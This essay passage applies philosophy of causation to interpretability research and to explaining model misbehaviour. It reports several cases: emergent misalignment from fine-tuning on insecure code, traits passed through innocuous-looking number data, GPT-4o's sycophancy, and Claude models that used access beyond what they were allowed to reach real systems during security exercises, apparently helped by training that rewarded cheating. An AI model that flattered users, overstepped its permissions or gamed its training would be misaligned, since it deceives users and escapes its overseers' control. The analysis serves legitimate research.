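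Expertise gives both groups of safety scientists a far longer list of conditions than a newspaper reader would think of, and a different rule for choosing from it. Others can check the reasons for each group's choice against the purpose of preventing another disaster. But each group still calls some conditions important and leaves others in the background. That choice matters to people outside safety science because activists, the Indian government and the plant's corporate owners have been disputing responsibility for the disaster ever since.

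## Choosing causes inside a neural network

Accident investigators have to work from whatever records survive, but researchers who study a language model can record every number it computes between taking in a prompt and producing the next word. With a few lines of code, they can also change any of those numbers and run the same prompt again, whereas a similar intervention in a chemical plant would be expensive or impossible. They still face the problem Mill described, because thousands of internal parts contribute to each word and any explanation short enough to read has to leave most of them out.

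A language model works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), which transforms the information at each position. Each attention head and MLP computes its output from the current lists and adds it to them, so each list is a running sum. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final position into a score for every possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use to test their methods, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

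### Why direct credit favors late layers

The final scores come from a sum, but the amount a part adds directly to the chosen word's score can understate how much that score depends on the part. In a toy network, an early part produces a value *a*, a later part produces *b* = 3*a*, and the output is 0.2*a* + *b*. When *a* is 1, *b* is 3 and the output is 3.2. The early part directly adds only 0.2 of this and the later part adds 3, so crediting each part with what it adds would give the later part nearly all the credit. But if a researcher sets *a* to zero, *b* also falls to zero, and so does the output.

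| Part | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| *a* (early) | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| *b* (late) | 3 | 3 |

To measure the direct effect of *a*, the researcher sets *a* to zero while holding *b* at 3. The direct and total effects of *a* are both correct answers to different questions, as with the inherited defect in phenylketonuria. Direct effects are appealing because they add up to the output, so one can read them as shares of it. The total effects add up to 6.2 because the 3 that passes from *a* through *b* is counted once for each.

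In a real network, much of the effect of early layers reaches the output only through later layers, so counting only direct effects gives late layers more of the credit. The result resembles the recency effect, but it comes from the method's arithmetic rather than from what people find easy to imagine.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use a score that counts every path. They scale each part's inputs to add up to 1, multiply the strengths along each path, and add up the results. In the toy network, *b* supplies 94% of the output directly and *a* supplies 6%. Since *b* gets all its input from *a*, *a* scores 6% plus 94%, or 100%, while *b* scores 94%. The order now matches the total effects. When Ameisen and colleagues removed internal units from a real model on 20 prompts, this score predicted the change in the output better than direct connections alone.

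Much of this research looks for a *circuit*, a subset of a model's parts and connections that accounts for how the model performs a task. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes the usual search, which starts at the output, finds the connections that matter there, and moves back to the parts those connections come from.

Researchers who keep only the parts of a neural network whose removal changes the output can miss early steps in how the network produces it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. He ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, but he would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, an early part of a network can affect a later part that the output depends on, even though removing the early part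 leaves the output unchanged.

This had happened in a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in a small model. One unit promoted the next item in a sequence, but the circuit included nothing that fed into it. Mueller recovered the missing steps by treating that unit's activity, rather than the next word, as the effect to explain. Units that detect particular numbers fed into units that detect lists of numbers, which fed into units that detect increasing sequences. Similarly, bacon became the better answer once the neighbor asked what caused the alarm rather than what caused his annoyance.

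### Removing a part or restoring it

Researchers can *ablate* part of a network by replacing its output with zero or with its average output over many texts. In activation patching, they replace it with the same part's output on another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its internal values. She then runs it on the other prompt, replaces one part's output with the saved value, and checks whether the model's output shifts between "Rome" and "Paris".

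The direction in which we copy a value between runs determines what we test. Suppose we want to explain why the model answers "Rome", so the Colosseum prompt is the *clean* one and the Louvre prompt is the *corrupted* one. If we put a part's corrupted value into the clean run and "Rome" disappears, the part is necessary. If we put its clean value into the corrupted run and "Rome" comes back, the part is sufficient.

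Suppose that two parts, A and B, affect the output only through a later part, C. If C needs both A and B, corrupting any one of the three in the clean run breaks the answer, so the corruption test identifies all three. Restoring only A or only B in the corrupted run doesn't bring back the answer, because the other is still corrupted, so the restoration test identifies only C. If either A or B is enough for C, corrupting just one of them does no harm, so the corruption test identifies only C. Restoring any one of the three brings back the answer, so the restoration test identifies them all.

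| Structure | Parts found by corrupting the clean run | Parts found by restoring the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive (C needs A and B) | A, B, C | C |
| Disjunctive (A or B is enough for C) | C | A, B, C |

A researcher who runs only one of the tests could therefore miss two of the three parts, and she can't tell which test to choose unless she already knows the structure.

Restoring values also tends to pick out late parts. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by promoting "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings back the answer, because its value in the clean run already reflects everything the earlier parts did. Corrupting one part at a time shows that the head and both words were necessary too.

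An automated search can add its own order effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes a program that restores parts one after another and leaves each discarded part restored. Suppose the output needs both A and B. The program restores A, detects no change and discards A as irrelevant. It then restores B, which brings the answer back, so it adds B to the circuit. If the program had checked B first, it would have kept only A. As with the chairman's casting vote, the condition that completes the set gets the credit, but here the order itself is an arbitrary result of how someone wrote the program.

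*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns researchers not to call a set of parts "the mechanism" just because patching it changed the output. The experiment shows that intervening on those parts is one way to shift the output on average. Patching other parts might work equally well, and the chosen ones may not have been necessary on a particular prompt. Running both tests, as Heimersheim and Nanda recommend, partly addresses these problems.

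### The comparison prompt as a foil

The corrupted prompt is the foil. If we compare the Colosseum prompt with the Louvre prompt, we find the parts of the network that deal with the landmark. We find the parts that register the language if we instead compare the Colosseum prompt with its Italian translation, even though the sentence to explain is the same.

Comparing two runs of a network doesn't reveal the parts that do the same thing in both, however necessary they are. If a researcher compares a run on "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with a run on "Joe Biden is the leader of", she will find parts that distinguish the two people but not the parts that make the answer a country, for the same reason that investigators of a plane crash don't mention gravity.

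Ablation has a foil too, though researchers may give it less thought. Setting a part's output to zero compares the actual run with one in which that part adds nothing, which may never happen in normal use. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports the objection that replacing the output with either zero or an average takes the model too far from states it could reach. Researchers have to decide what counts as the normal alternative, much as users of Halpern and Hitchcock's theory have to supply the normality ordering.

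### Backups and misplaced edits

Researchers soon found overdetermination inside networks. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and the model gives it about 80% of the time, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). Wang and colleagues explained the behavior with 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven main classes. When they ablated the *name-mover* heads, the class that promotes the right name, backup heads that had been mostly inactive began promoting it instead.

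In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. They were surprised to find this even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might have encouraged redundancy.

The compensation is only partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate from this work of about 70%. If a head adds 10 points to a word's score and the backups restore 7, removing the head lowers the score by only 3, so the removal test captures less than a third of the head's contribution.

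A backup head is like Billy if he threw his rock only when Suzy's missed the bottle. Mueller argues that removal tests also miss causes when several are active and each is enough to produce the effect, as when the two passengers ring the bell at once.

A different problem arose when researchers tried to confirm their explanations by editing models. They would locate the layers that seemed to store a fact, change the weights there (the numbers a model learns in training), and take a successful edit as confirmation. Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the located layers were a poor guide to where edits worked best. They point out that a successful edit in one place doesn't show that the edit had to be made there, or that this was the best place for it. Similarly, the thermostat explained the dryer fire, but the householder could do more about the lint.

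### Anthropic's attribution graphs

Attention heads and single neurons often do many unrelated jobs, so they are awkward to name as causes. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a method that uses smaller units, called *features*. Ameisen and colleagues trained a *replacement model* that uses these features to imitate the original model's MLPs. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something people can recognize, such as Texas. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model released in October 2024.

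For each prompt, the method produces an *attribution graph*. Its nodes include the active features, and its arrows show how much each node contributed to later ones and to the output. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features for naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features together promote "Austin". A direct path also runs from Dallas to Austin, bypassing Texas.

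Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, found using a similar prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento".

This is good evidence that the intermediate step affects the answer, but it doesn't show how much the shortcut contributed. The researchers also went further than removing features, setting them to negative multiples of their usual values. Ameisen and colleagues found that setting features to zero often changed the output little. They suspect that their experiments capture the mechanisms incompletely.

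In one rhyming couplet, the first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Changing these features there affected the final word, but making the same change at later positions did not. An explanation that names only the features promoting "rabbit" just before the word appears would leave out the point where the model could most easily have produced a different rhyme.

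### What the graphs leave out

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so the researchers prune it to the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues give an example of what this costs. Their completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | .87 |
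| 137 | .83 |
| 55 (default setting) | .70 |
| 27 | .58 |

Franklin-Hall's trade-off between saying little and explaining much can be measured here. The measurements don't determine where to set the threshold, and the researchers call their choice arbitrary.

Some of the model's computation is missing from the graph even before pruning. In tests on an 18-layer research model, the largest replacement model predicted the same most likely next token as the original only half the time. To make the two match on a given prompt, the researchers add *error nodes*, which supply the difference without explaining it. In the graph for a disguised request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised text were error nodes, so nobody could trace what led the model to refuse.

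The graphs also treat the attention patterns as fixed. One prompt was a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the model's answer, "B", to features that were active on the text after "(B)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, the step most people would want explained.

Lindsey and colleagues make other omissions that Mill would have recognized. They concentrate on the "interesting" part of each computation and mostly leave out what they call "boring" circuits. When the model adds two numbers, for example, many features indicate only that the problem involves numbers. The model needs these features, as a fire needs oxygen, but they don't explain why it gave one number and not another.

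Negative conditions, such as a feature being inactive, are harder to find. Features for a familiar name normally suppress the "can't answer" features, which represent being unable to answer a question. To explain why the model made something up, researchers may need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but a graph of active features doesn't include them. Ameisen and colleagues identified them by comparing a prompt about the basketball player Michael Jordan with one about an unknown "Michael Batkin". As with the absent sentinel, we notice the inactive features only by comparing the case with one in which they were active.

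Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even in these cases, they describe only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published examples come from the successes, so they show what the method can reveal but not how Claude 3.5 Haiku typically works.

### Several circuits for one task

More than one circuit can pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behavior, and that several algorithms could match a network's internal workings under intervention.

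Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in language models, chiefly GPT-2. They searched for a set of connections that could do the John-and-Mary task with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both. Each circuit favored the right name over the wrong one in every test, which is an easier standard than producing the right name as the next word.

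The two circuits are less independent than this suggests. Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance, but two random selections of the same sizes (3.56% and 3.97% of the model's connections) would share only about 46 connections. When the researchers removed the first circuit and kept everything else, 1,193 of the second circuit's connections were still in place, yet accuracy fell to 46.2%, which is no better than guessing. Either the second circuit needs the connections it shares with the first, or the rest of the model interferes with it.

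Chen and colleagues also compared 20 circuits, which averaged about 930 connections each, and found that only 11 connections appeared in every one. Those 11 alone achieved over 90% accuracy, and three of them alone achieved 86.7%. When the researchers excluded these three, the search no longer found an accurate circuit for the whole task.

The task mixes two kinds of sentence, which differ in whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening pair. For each kind separately, the search found accurate circuits without any of the three, so they are not an indispensable core for either kind. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) explains how standard methods can overlook such a mixture. These methods average each connection's importance over all the examples and return a single circuit, without checking whether the model processes all the examples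 in the same way.

The three connections also show why testing parts one at a time can mislead. Chen and colleagues removed them from the full model in every combination:

| Core connections removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

A researcher who removed one connection at a time would conclude that none mattered. The result resembles the urn game in which the player drew three colored balls and needed only two. But the three connections form a single chain from the input to the output, and breaking a chain once should do as much harm as breaking it twice. So there must be other routes, which this experiment doesn't identify.

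Chen and colleagues contrast their circuits with backup heads, which are mostly idle until something else fails. They say their circuits are all active when the model runs normally, which would make the circuits more like passengers who have all rung the bell. However, their main test runs each circuit with the rest of the model set to zero. This shows that the circuit is sufficient in very unusual conditions, but not how much it contributes when the whole model is running.

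They attribute the large number of circuits to the running sum. In a large network, many different sets of connections add up to roughly the same score, just as many different handfuls of coins add up to roughly the same amount. The sums don't have to match exactly, because the right name only has to score higher than the wrong one. Under some simplifying assumptions, Chen and colleagues prove that a task can have several accurate circuits with little overlap.

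Older search methods are unstable as well. When Chen and colleagues changed the order in which one program checked the attention heads within each layer, it returned different circuits. These had 353 connections on average, and 174 were common to all of them, so about half of a typical circuit depended on an arbitrary ordering. Another method returned different circuits when the researchers changed only the names in the sentences.

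*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews other evidence that a model can run several algorithms side by side for the same task, and mentions a parallel in biology, where structurally different elements can perform the same function. Two explanations that describe different circuits can then both be true, like the insurer's and the engineer's answers about the dryer fire, as long as neither claims to give *the* mechanism. Chen and colleagues draw much the same conclusion, and still regard the circuits researchers find as meaningful and causally relevant.

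### Testing a partial explanation by its predictions

Supporters of these methods can reply that an explanation doesn't have to be complete or unique to be useful. "The model used Texas as an intermediate step" leaves out nearly everything that happened inside the model, but it correctly predicts what happens when someone replaces Texas with California.

To test an explanation in this way, researchers label the features, use the graph to predict an intervention's effect, and then try the intervention on the original model. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groupings before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the labels or groupings to fit the results. However, some of the predictions could hardly have failed, because their intervention method guarantees certain direct effects of one feature on another. Predictions about the indirect effects further along, above all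 on the output, are the real test of the graph.

An addition problem shows how precise the predictions can be. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one path in Claude 3.5 Haiku that handles the last digit and others that handle the approximate size of the answer. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model output 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, as one would expect if separate paths handle the size and the last digit, and the 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model output 91.

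More systematic tests also gave mixed results. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the measured effect of removing the first feature. The rank correlation was .72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly. When they made the same changes in the replacement model and the original, the results were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for single steps than for long chains, because each additional link, as Mill warned, is another point where the chain can fail.

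Researchers test a circuit by corrupting everything outside it and checking whether the model still performs the task. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using a wide range of prompts, because patching results don't extend to prompts unlike those in the test. Mueller recommends setting aside test examples that differ in controlled ways from the ones used to find the circuit, so that a circuit that merely fits the original examples is more likely to fail.

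Two very different circuits can pass the same test, as those of Chen and colleagues did. To decide which one better describes the model, researchers would need an intervention for which the two predict different results, such as cutting connections that belong to only one of them. Someone who wants to change the model's behavior also needs to compare interventions inside the circuit with interventions elsewhere, because the edits Hase and colleagues studied could succeed in layers that the explanation had not singled out.

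## Prompt, fine-tuning or pretraining as the cause of a model's behaviour

Looking inside a network can show how it turned one prompt into one answer. But people who ask why a chatbot has started flattering everyone usually want to know what its developers changed.

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In *pretraining*, a network learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. In *fine-tuning*, developers adjust the network's weights again, using either a much smaller set of example conversations or reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. They also write a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The user's prompt comes last.

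Every answer a model gives depends on its pretraining, its fine-tuning and the prompt. When a chatbot misbehaves, though, few people blame its pretraining, which may have ended a year ago and on which its good answers depend just as much. The latest change stands out because it is an event rather than a lasting state, and because it was present for this week's answers but not last week's. Two series of experiments show how much an explanation can leave out when it names only the latest change, even if that change was necessary for the behaviour.

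### Insecure code and the villain already in the model

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code. Each reply contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the reply did not mention. The model then wrote insecure code, but it also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice among the model's answers. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

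Betley and colleagues also trained two kinds of control model. One learned from secure code written for the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure code, but in its examples the users had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned in the usual tests, so the insecure code was not enough by itself, and the examples also had to show it being given to users who hadn't asked for it.

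The control with the willing users can also produce misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4.1 and added to the test questions wording like that of the training examples, about preparing materials for a class. Misaligned answers rose from almost none to 7.1%, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. With GPT-4o the figure was only 0.3%.

Other researchers have reproduced the main effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on insecure code raised GPT-4o's misalignment by 13.4 percentage points on a general benchmark and by 23.1 points on a test of deception. Fine-tuning on bad advice also causes misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four openly available models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then had another model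 grade their answers to eight open-ended questions. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned, compared with at most 0.42% after fine-tuning on good advice from the same fields.

Both versions of each model had the same pretraining, so the difference between them must come from the advice. But this comparison cannot show what pretraining contributed. Testing that requires giving different starting models the same fine-tuning. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites work that found no emergent misalignment when Qwen3-32B was trained on insecure code. In its own tests, models that started out better aligned tended to lose more alignment (r = −.60), though they may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), by contrast, reports that training on insecure code reduced alignment in all four model families it covers.

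As with phenylketonuria, the actual difference-maker depends on the comparison. The fine-tuning data is the actual difference-maker among copies of GPT-4o that were fine-tuned differently. When different models are all fine-tuned on the same insecure code, the actual difference-maker is how the models differed beforehand.

Researchers can now observe some of the features a model had before fine-tuning. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal values down into features. They trained it on part of GPT-4o's pretraining text, so that it would pick up features the model had formed early. Of its 2.1 million features, they examined 1,000 whose activity had risen after fine-tuning on bad advice, and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest represents what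 they call a "toxic persona". When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, which had not been fine-tuned on the bad advice, the model gave misaligned answers. Weakening it in the misaligned versions made them behave better.

Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four models. In one model, strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% for fine-tuning. Strengthening randomly chosen features almost never had this effect, so tampering with the network doesn't by itself explain the result.

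Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning undoes earlier safety training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes this in its subtitle as "eroding" a model's alignment. But Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. This suggests that the loss of safety training can't fully explain the effect.

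Tracing the features to particular pretraining texts is much harder. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the ones that most activated the harmful features, and kept finding stories about villains, domination and harmful power. They used an open collection of documents because the companies that made the models have not published their pretraining data. Fine-tuning models on the documents they found did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that another model wrote from the same material did.

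That result is weaker evidence against villain stories as a cause than it seems. The stories might help form a feature during pretraining even if they aren't the kind of text that strengthens it later, just as the sulphur in Mill's gunpowder contributes to the explosion but can't set it off by itself. A direct test would be to pretrain a model without such stories and then fine-tune it on insecure code.

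### A preference hidden in numbers

Anyone who read the fine-tuning data in the insecure-code experiment would see something wrong with it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a case in which the data looks harmless. They gave a "teacher" model a preference, such as a love of cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named cats more often than before, an effect they called *subliminal learning*.

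The student picked up the teacher's preference when both began as the same model, but the researchers did not find this effect between models that had started pretraining from different random weights. Their explanation is that training a student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs pulls its weights towards the teacher's. If the two began with the same weights, this also moves the student towards the teacher's preference. A student with different starting weights can learn to produce the same numbers without moving towards that preference.

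The explanation "Fine-tuning on the numbers made it love cats" names the triggering event but leaves out a background condition that nobody could discover by reading the numbers.

Researchers still disagree about how strict this condition is. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared starting point is required, while *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) says only that subliminal learning succeeds "primarily" with one. The most thorough test so far comes from Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used small models that share the same design and pretraining text but differ in their starting weights, in the order in which they read the text, or in both. They counted how often a student favored the teacher's animal more than every control student did:

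| What teacher and student had in common | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights but not reading order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Reading order but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the last row is far above chance, so a trait can pass between models that don't share a starting point. But the effect is then usually tiny, and in these models the largest transfers between different models often came after training so long that it also damaged the student's language ability. For numbers, a shared starting point still makes a very large difference.

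Whether the teacher and student began as the same model matters much less when the student learns from the teacher's full list of probabilities for the next token, rather than just from the numbers the teacher chose. In that setting, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs that began as the same model. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings.

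The student's earlier training matters in another way. Tang and colleagues took copies of a student from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each on the same numbers from the same teacher. The later copies generally acquired more of the preference, while a copy from early in pretraining acquired little.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, add two more conditions. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose *rank* limits how complicated a change it can make. They found that the effect was weak when the rank was very low or very high, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find it after training all the weights of one small model, so the add-on isn't always needed.

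The other condition is the system prompt. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned student models on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that introduced the students as ChatGPT. With a rank of 8, the students mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under the same prompt, but in only 0.9% under one that introduced them as Qwen. Someone who tested them with only the Qwen prompt would conclude that the fine-tuning had no effect, and someone who saw both results might call the prompt the cause.

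### Tracing an answer back to training documents

Researchers can use *training-data attribution* to study which documents within a training set mattered most for a particular answer, instead of comparing whole stages of training. Its best-known method, the *influence function*, estimates how an answer would change if developers trained the model again without one document.

Training the model again for every document would be hopelessly expensive, so the method uses calculus. Suppose that training found the weights with the lowest average error across *n* documents. If we give one document slightly less weight in that average, the lowest point moves slightly, and the answer changes with it. The estimated effect of removing the document is

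(1/*n*) × *a* · *H*⁻¹*d*,

where *d* measures how the error on that document responds to a small change in each weight, and *a* measures how the answer does. *H* describes how sharply the average error rises as the weights move away from their trained values. If it rises sharply, the other documents are holding the weights in place, and removing one makes little difference. For a network with billions of weights, nobody can calculate *H* exactly, so each practical method approximates it.

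The formula describes a very small change to one training set, which is a limitation when many documents contain the same information. Suppose, as an invented example, that if *k* documents name a country's capital, the model gives the right answer with probability *k*/(*k* + 10). With 90 such documents, the probability is 90%. Removing one lowers it by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so each document seems to have done almost nothing, like each of the passengers who all ring the bell. Adding up these effects for all 90 gives an expected drop of about 9 points, but removing all 90 would lower the probability to zero.

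For the same reason, an influence estimate can't settle whether pretraining or fine-tuning caused an answer. Its foil is always the same model trained on nearly the same data, and removing all of pretraining would be a large change.

The estimates may be wrong even for small changes. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites four studies from 2020 to 2024 that found influence functions fragile, numerically unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. Researchers can check the estimates by removing the documents and retraining, but this is rarely practical because it takes so much computing. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, reports that checking its attributions this way took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or nearly eight months on a single GPU.

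An easier check is whether the top-ranked documents look relevant. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier evaluations on pretraining data did not explicitly verify even this, and that a document can score highly because it shares some other feature with the question. For example, a search for the documents that taught a model to be polite in French might just return documents in French.

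This check is reasonable for facts, but subliminal learning shows that it can fail for other behavior. The documents that made the student model prefer cats contained only numbers, so a method that correctly ranked them first would fail a check that looks for mentions of cats.

Different attribution methods can also give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that any one approach may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. This is a practical danger because people hope to use attribution to decide which authors and artists an AI company should pay.

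In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) present a newer method for tracing a model's answer to its training documents. They train the finished model slightly towards the answer and slightly away from it, then see which documents it predicts better or worse. They report better results than earlier methods on models whose training data is public, but still call attribution a "fundamental open problem".

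### What companies named after an incident

When a deployed model misbehaves, its developer usually has to explain why within days, far too soon to finish experiments like these. Explanations published in 2025 and 2026 show which conditions companies name first, and sometimes which they add after more thought.

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, named one mistake, focusing too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called that post "relatively thin".

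OpenAI published a much fuller account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model seemed slightly "off", but the company released it anyway because trial users liked it.

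This list includes several kinds of condition that quick explanations tend to omit. The training changes seem to have caused the sycophancy only in combination, which would explain why testing each one alone revealed nothing. The missing test is a negative condition, like the absent sentinel. If a reward signal had been holding sycophancy "in check", some tendency towards it must already have existed, and OpenAI did not explain where that tendency came from.

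People outside OpenAI could see much less. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted GPT-4o's system prompt. He compared it with the prompt in use after OpenAI withdrew the update, and pointed to differences that could have caused the flattery. But OpenAI had changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery while preparing to withdraw the update, so some of those differences may have been part of the fix.

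xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did blame instructions when its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X in July 2025 and, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports, called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said that a software update had brought back a set of outdated instructions about how to interpret users' posts. Dataconomy reports that these included telling Grok to "tell it like it is" and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI's statement, which appears in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), called the update the "root cause" and said it was "independent of the underlying language model".

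The update was independent of the model in the sense that xAI had not changed the model that day, but the model could still have made a difference. Dubiński and colleagues happened to test a system prompt worded much like the update, which told GPT-4.1 to "tell it like it is", not to worry about offending people, and to reflect the tone of the post. Neither the ordinary GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code became misaligned. Versions trained on insecure code, with a system prompt that called the model malicious and evil, gave especially high rates of misaligned answers.

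In that experiment, the instructions were harmful only in combination with a certain kind of training. The result shows that xAI would have needed to try the same instructions on other models before ruling out that Grok's training was at fault. It doesn't show that the training was at fault, because Grok is a different model and was also replying to extremist posts, which the experiment did not include.

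Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) that Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems at three organizations during security exercises. It cited a misconfiguration that left internet access open after a misunderstanding with the outside firm that ran the test environment. The prompt had also told the models that they had no internet access, without saying where they could and couldn't search. Anthropic added that more monitoring could have revealed the problem sooner. It considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test).

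A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed more to the models. It still named the operational failure, but added two alignment failures. One was "motivated reasoning", since the models may have interpreted signs that the systems were real in a way that fitted the prompt. The other was a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic also suspected that flawed training exercises, which reward a model for cheating, had contributed.

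Two comparisons support the longer list. The three incidents involved three different Claude models, all given internet access by mistake. One continued after recognizing that it had reached real systems, while another stopped. Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled experiment, but the difference suggests that the choice of model mattered as well as the open connection. The UK AI Security Institute had also reported that one of the same models, Claude Mythos 5, took unauthorized actions on the internet in a test where the testers had given it access on purpose, so a misconfiguration can't explain those actions.

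The evidence about training is less direct. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises, and in simulations it misbehaved more severely than it had before that training. Such exercises can therefore be enough to produce similar behavior, but they may not have been necessary for the actual incidents, and Anthropic presents their connection to those incidents as a hypothesis.

| Incident | Named at first | Added later | Still unexplained |
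|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Too much focus on short-term feedback | Combined training changes, weakened main reward, no test for sycophancy, decision to release | Where the underlying tendency came from |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Outdated instructions restored by an update, extremist posts on X | – | What the model's training contributed |
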